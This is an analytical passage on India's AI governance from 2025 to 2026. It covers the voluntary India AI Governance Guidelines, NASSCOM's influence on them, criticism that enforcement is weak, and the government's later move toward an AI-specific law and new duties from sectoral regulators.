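In July 2025 MeitY appointed a new committee to draft a national framework, which it released on 5 November as the *India AI Governance Guidelines*. The committee concluded that existing laws cover many AI risks and that "a separate law to regulate AI is not needed", given its assessment of the risks at the time. Sectoral regulators would regulate the uses of AI but not the underlying technology.

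Firms are to adopt voluntary principles, commitments and standards, publish transparency reports and give people a way to complain. Liability is to be graded according to a company's role in the supply chain, how risky the system is and whether the company took proper care. A developer that tested its model and disclosed the faults would presumably bear less of the blame for a bad chatbot than a lender that deployed it without checking it. The committee did not work out how to divide liability and left the rules for later. It recommended amending the Information Technology Act, which does not make clear how its categories apply to AI companies. For example, the Act protects intermediaries from liability for other people's content, but the committee thought this protection would not extend to many systems that generate or alter content.

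Three bodies are to support the regulators. An AI Governance Group coordinates policy across government, a Technology and Policy Expert Committee advises it, and the AI Safety Institute does research and testing. None of them is an AI regulator. The action plan also includes a system for recording AI incidents, which NASSCOM described as non-punitive.

| Subject | What the industry asked for | What the guidelines provide |
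|---|---|---|
| AI statute | Use existing laws, find gaps, then make targeted changes | No separate law at this stage; targeted amendments; new laws possible in the long term |
| Enforcement | Sectoral regulators and a coordinating office | Sectoral regulators and an AI Governance Group |
| Codes | Self-regulation or co-regulation where it can work | Voluntary measures, some of which may become mandatory |
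| Liability | Intervention in proportion to risk | Liability graded by role, risk and care taken |
| Incidents | Voluntary reports without punishment (DSCI) | A national incident system |
| Copyright | An exception for text and data mining, with an opt-out | Advice to DPIIT to consider allowing mining while protecting rights holders |

NASSCOM welcomed the guidelines on 7 November, calling the passage on a separate law a "near-verbatim reflection of our position", according to New Kerala's *India's AI Breakthrough*. The agency report in The Week, *AI Governance Guidelines balanced innovation-centred Nasscom* (2025), said the guidelines were in effect "an operationalisation" of the model that the industry, led by NASSCOM, had "consistently proposed".

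The committee's position is close to NASSCOM's, but it kept more options open than this praise suggests. It expected that some voluntary measures might become mandatory as the industry matured, with sectoral regulators enforcing them. It also allowed for additional obligations in sensitive uses or to protect vulnerable groups, and its long-term plan includes drafting new laws as risks and capabilities change. The committee had postponed the decision on a statute, and NASSCOM's approach also leaves room for an eventual law, so the two do not conflict.

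### Agreement and influence

NASSCOM had access to policymakers. In February 2024 it held a closed-door workshop on synthetic media for officials from MeitY, the telecommunications department and the office of the Principal Scientific Adviser (Nasscom, *Public Policy Monthly Mailer*, March 2024). The subcommittee on AI governance aimed to align its recommendations with the work of NASSCOM, the OECD and NITI Aayog, according to the Internet Governance Project (2025). The committee behind the November guidelines also reviewed public feedback before finishing them. NASSCOM therefore likely had some influence.

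The government might have chosen the same policy without NASSCOM. Satish and Syal had recommended self-regulation for low-risk AI in 2021, before NASSCOM published any of its codes. The November committee took its seven principles from the Reserve Bank's committee on AI in finance. It also favoured a light approach chiefly because it saw AI as a source of economic growth and jobs. Better evidence of NASSCOM's influence would be a draft that officials changed after NASSCOM objected, with a record of why.

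The government also went against NASSCOM on specific questions. MeitY proposed binding labelling rules two weeks before it released its November guidelines, which favoured voluntary measures, and it made labelling mandatory the following February. NASSCOM had seats on the copyright committee, but the other members rejected its detailed proposal despite some support for NASSCOM's position in the guidelines. MeitY sided with the majority.

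## The dispute over enforcement and the turn towards a law, 2025 to 2026

The India AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 relied mostly on voluntary measures, as NASSCOM had asked. Critics objected that such measures do little without enforcement, and by June 2026 the minister responsible for AI was calling for a law.

### Why enforcement matters

A month after the guidelines came out, Malhotra (2025), a researcher at the Digital Futures Lab in Goa, warned in *What It Will Take for India’s New AI Governance Guidelines to Work* that good actors could carry the burden of compliance while bad actors slipped through. Malhotra also warned that dominant firms could bend the standards to their advantage.

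Suppose two lenders offer similar chatbots. One pays to test its chatbot in Hindi and Marathi, keeps logs and employs people to handle complaints. The other does none of this but makes the same promises on its website. Borrowers can't see the difference, so the careful lender has higher costs and no extra customers, and its managers will eventually question paying for the tests.

Enforcement would change this. If the careless lender had to report serious failures, the public would learn of them. An independent auditor could check the lender's promises, and a borrower with a right to redress could make it pay for her losses. Malhotra wants mandatory, public incident reports and clear audit rules with independent oversight. The guidelines let each deployer design its own complaints process and don't specify what remedies it must offer.

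The risk of a bad reputation could also deter a firm from carelessness, but only if its customers can go elsewhere. Malhotra cites a market study by the Competition Commission of India, which found that a few large companies dominate several levels of the AI industry. A borrower who changes lenders may find that the new lender's chatbot runs on the same model.

Malhotra's examples from Indian history are less convincing because they show that oversight can fail even when it has the force of law. They include the scandals at the IT company Satyam and around the jeweller Nirav Modi, which happened despite binding laws on accounting and banking, and corruption at the Medical Council of India, which used to regulate doctors and had statutory powers.

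The voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023 are a better test. According to Malhotra, MIT Technology Review found in a 2024 assessment that the companies had made progress on technical measures such as red teaming and watermarks, but had failed on consumer protection, the use of personal data without consent, and environmental damage. This roughly fits the objection, since the companies neglected duties that protect outsiders.

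### Whom the critics had in mind

Most of this criticism concerns government policy, not NASSCOM's codes. Malhotra was writing about the national guidelines. Tech Policy Press' *India's AI Governance Guidelines Report a Medley of Approaches*, which was about the earlier report by the government's subcommittee, argued that voluntary commitments create no effective obligations towards citizens, and that self-regulation takes decisions about AI out of democratic politics and depends on the goodwill of technology companies.

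Law School Policy Review (2026) questioned whether non-binding guidelines were adequate for a country whose organisations reportedly faced more than 2,000 cyberattacks a week on average in 2025. That figure shows a serious danger, but it isn't evidence against voluntary codes in particular, because attackers would ignore a statute too. The journal's argument that soft law depends heavily on strong enforcement is more relevant.

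Fewer critics have addressed NASSCOM's codes directly. The clearest example is MediaNama, which asked in 2023 how anyone would implement the generative AI guidelines. But the enforcement objection applies more strongly to NASSCOM's codes than to the national guidelines, which at least provide for an incident system and rely on sectoral regulators with legal powers. NASSCOM has neither, and its playbook disclaims any role in dividing accountability between companies.

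The concern about dominant firms also applies. Large companies can write a standard so demanding that small rivals can't afford to comply, or so loose that it costs the large companies nothing. The playbook is more open to the criticism that it is too loose, because it has no measures of success and drew most of its named contributors from companies.

### Mohanty's interviews

Mohanty's 2025 paper for the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras is the fullest defence of self-regulation in India. Mohanty later helped write the national guidelines, so the paper also helps explain the thinking behind them.

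He interviewed more than a dozen experts, all anonymously. His notes describe government officials, executives at technology companies and industry associations, lawyers, policy consultants and the leader of a community of technologists, but nobody from a consumer or digital rights group. He takes the sceptics' case largely from published work. Anonymity may have made officials and executives more candid, but readers can't tell how common each view was.

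The main disagreement was over high-risk AI. Some experts wanted to limit self-regulation to low-risk uses, where mistakes do less damage while firms work out good practices. Others wanted it to cover high-risk uses too, because firms have more reputation to lose in those uses and regulators could watch the results before deciding on binding rules. Regulators could do this only if they had access to the results, which a voluntary code does not guarantee.

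Officials also wanted companies to adapt global principles to India, for example by checking for bias related to caste, religion and language. Executives replied that this would require deep local knowledge, changes to their product plans and Indian data for testing. They were also wary of disclosure, and one feared that documents such as model cards would expose trade secrets and create security weaknesses. NASSCOM's own technical guide, however, recommends model cards.

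Mohanty thought that AI risks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats would probably need binding rules. But he thought "superintelligence" might not need regulation yet, because the risk was unclear and there was no tangible evidence of harm. This is close to NASSCOM's argument for waiting until harm is observable, and it has the same weakness, because evidence of a catastrophe would come too late to prevent it.

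### Substitutes for legal force

Mohanty accepts that self-regulation is unlikely to work without incentives. The strongest incentive he proposes is access to public money. The government could require companies to adopt a voluntary code before they bid for contracts or receive grants under the IndiaAI Mission, its AI development programme. A careless firm would lose business, and if the contract included the code's requirements, the government could sue over a breach.

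In October 2026 the government said it would draw up a panel of approved firms and start-ups that could compete for its AI work, as The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026) reported. The government could make red teaming or audits a condition of joining the panel, but this would not apply to a private lender that never sells to the state.

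His other measures depend more on the firm's cooperation:

- **Transparency reports.** A company would publish its red-teaming results, impact assessments and efforts to reduce risk. This helps outsiders compare firms, but without an audit they can't tell what a company has left out.
- **Certification and voluntary audits.** An independent auditor or standards body would check the company's processes. A certificate could help the careful lender prove that it is careful, which is a partial answer to Malhotra. The careless lender simply doesn't apply.
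- **Peer monitoring.** Competitors and civil society would report violations. Mohanty cites India's code for advertising, but anyone can see a misleading advertisement, while a rival can't see a lender's training data or test logs.
- **Hearings.** Regulators and members of Parliament would question companies about their commitments. This could embarrass a large company but is impractical for thousands of small ones.

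Certification works best when the customer is powerful. A foreign bank that hires an Indian IT company can demand an audit and switch to another supplier, so exporters have a commercial reason to comply. A borrower in Pune can't do this, so NASSCOM's codes are more likely to work for its large exporting members than for firms that serve Indian consumers.

A self-regulatory organisation could go further by expelling firms that break its code, but Mohanty thinks it may be too early to create one for AI. Similar bodies in online gaming, digital media and streaming have had trouble with the government, the legal authority to set them up is sometimes unclear, and they can end up deciding who enters a market. These are good reasons for caution, but without such a body, his scheme has no one to punish a firm that breaks its promises.

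He gives the AI Safety Institute a supporting role, setting benchmarks and comparing companies' reports but not, at first, making or enforcing rules. Tech Policy Press' *AI Safety Institutes Crop Up Around the World Helpful or Hype* is sceptical of this approach, arguing that non-binding standards from a body without regulatory powers bring little real scrutiny. An institute can still discover that a model is unsafe if the developer lets it test the model.

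None of the substitutes gives an injured customer a remedy. Mohanty hopes voluntary complaints procedures will make people more aware of their legal rights, but a firm that sets up its own procedure can decide what to offer.

Much of the pressure on firms comes from the possibility of a law. Mohanty reports a "tacit understanding" that the government would introduce binding rules if self-regulation did not work. He also found that companies take a standard from MeitY or the Reserve Bank more seriously than one from the Telecommunication Engineering Centre, because the first two can use legal powers. NASSCOM has no such powers, so its codes depend on firms believing that the government might act.

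### The government changes its position

On 19 December 2025 the government told the upper house of Parliament that India did not need a single AI law at that stage, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). But on 11 June 2026 the electronics and IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that the country did need a new AI-specific law. He argued that the world had changed too much since Parliament passed the Information Technology Act in 2000, according to Nadkarni's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* (2026).

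S. Krishnan, by then the top civil servant at MeitY, took up the idea on 3 July. He thought existing law had dealt adequately with early concerns about deepfakes, but said that "probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation" (The Pioneer, *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary*, 2026). On 9 July he said the government would consult interested groups and begin drafting (Nadkarni, 2026).

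That summer, the Delhi High Court ordered the removal of five deepfake posts about a member of Parliament, and the Bombay High Court told platforms to take down false AI-generated material about a cabinet minister. The Bombay judges also asked why platforms had no effective process of their own, which forced victims to go to court. Existing law worked for both politicians, but many people can't afford a lawsuit.

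The law also remained unclear on whether chatbots count as "intermediaries", which can escape liability for other people's content. When a member of Parliament asked, a junior minister replied that it depended on the service and what the AI system did. The drafting committee had pointed out the same uncertainty the previous November.

On 8 October, Vaishnaw said that India needed a regulatory framework for AI and that he would ask MeitY for a consultation paper within a month. The paper would focus on safety and cover deepfakes, cybersecurity, psychological disorders and skills. On 23 October he said that the risks of AI now warranted a law and additional regulation.

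Vaishnaw still saw a role for self-regulation. He said on 8 October that the industry had to take "primary responsibility" for the risks. He also said that legislation alone could not govern AI and called for a "techno-legal solution", according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). Mohanty uses "techno-legal" to mean building legal principles into a system's design, for example through software that manages people's consent. A law could therefore set a few duties and let firms choose the technical means, much as NASSCOM's codes do.

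The consultation paper had not appeared by 6 December, when Hindustan Times published *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). The ministry's explanation gives some support to NASSCOM's argument that AI changes faster than governments can write rules. But the developments the ministry cited could also make a voluntary playbook from 2024 outdated.

EconoTimes noted that Vaishnaw did not say what had prompted the change. He and Krishnan cited the age of the Information Technology Act and the growing risks of AI as reasons, but neither cited evidence that firms had ignored voluntary codes. The change is therefore little evidence of whether NASSCOM's codes worked, but it does show that the government no longer accepted NASSCOM's view that existing law, with targeted changes, would be enough for now.

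### New duties for banks and telecom companies

Sectoral regulators moved faster than MeitY. On 24 June the Reserve Bank published draft guidance on managing the risks of models, including AI systems and models that lenders get from other companies. It would apply to banks and non-bank finance companies, so the lender in Pune could no longer leave its chatbot's risks to the supplier. The Reserve Bank had also given the institutions it regulates until 30 June to submit board-approved assessments of their readiness for cyberattacks that use the most advanced AI.

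At the end of October, the telecom regulator then proposed that telecom companies report serious AI failures to it. They would also be directly responsible for anything that goes wrong with the AI in their networks and services, including AI they buy from vendors, according to Hindustan Times' *TRAI wants telcos to report serious AI failures to the regulator* (2026). If the regulator adopts and enforces the proposal, careless operators will find it harder to hide failures or blame a supplier.

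Both drafts follow NASSCOM's advice to leave AI to sectoral regulators, although DSCI had wanted incident reports to be voluntary.

### NASSCOM's chairman asks for binding rules

Srikanth Velamakanni became NASSCOM's chairman in April 2026, and his priorities included restoring revenue growth at IT firms, according to Rediff's *Nasscom To Focus On AI Integration And Revenue Growth* (2026). He also runs Fractal, one of the companies that helped build the Resource Kit.

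On 4 October the Press Trust of India asked him and other industry figures about the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pact that President Trump and leading AI companies had signed the week before. The companies had promised internal controls, oversight teams and independent audits. Business Standard's *Industry experts call for India-specific AI safety rules, not US model* (2026) quoted his reply: "Voluntary, self-regulatory approaches are necessary but woefully insufficient."

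Velamakanni argued that AI models were becoming more capable and gaining more freedom to act, so safety had to stay ahead of capability to prevent catastrophes. He wanted binding rules on transparency and AI incidents, among other subjects. He said strong, technically competent regulators had improved safety and public trust in industries such as pharmaceuticals and aviation without stopping innovation.

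The comparison is bold for the head of a trade association that had warned against prescriptive rules. Regulators approve new medicines before companies can sell them and certify aircraft before airlines can fly them. Similar approval for AI would be expensive, and start-ups would find it hardest to afford. But both industries still develop new products, which is evidence against the claim that binding rules must stop innovation.

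His statement is also narrower than it may seem. Binding rules need not come from a single AI law, and drug and aviation regulators each cover one industry, which fits NASSCOM's preference for sectoral regulators. The catastrophic risks he described come mainly from the most advanced models, and most companies that build them are foreign. Amit Khanna of the consultancy Grant Thornton Bharat said in the same report that India focuses more on applications than on foundation models. Rules for the most advanced models might therefore have little effect on most of NASSCOM's Indian members, though they would affect some of its foreign members.

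Velamakanni also wanted people in India and other developing countries to keep their access to the most advanced models. Other experts disagreed about how far voluntary measures could go, and many favoured a mix of voluntary and binding rules, according to Rediff's *Why India Needs A Unique AI Safety Framework* (2026).

It is unclear whether NASSCOM shares its chairman's view. Business Standard identified him by both his NASSCOM and Fractal titles, and presented the call for binding rules as his own. NASSCOM's other public statements in 2026 don't settle the question. On 18 June, NASSCOM held a closed-door meeting in New Delhi with a technology project of the UN human rights office. IANS's *Nasscom calls for practical implementation of AI governance* (2026) reported that the two organisations afterwards called for AI governance to move from high-level principles to practical measures based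 on human rights. Such measures could mean either better checklists or legal duties.

In November, NASSCOM asked the government to prioritise AI-led transformation, cybersecurity, tax certainty and formal jobs in its next budget, according to IANS's *Tech industry seeks AI transformation fund, tax reforms in Budget 2027-28* (2026). An AI law was not among the four, but a budget request is an unlikely place to ask for one. NASSCOM will have a better chance to state its position when MeitY publishes the consultation paper.
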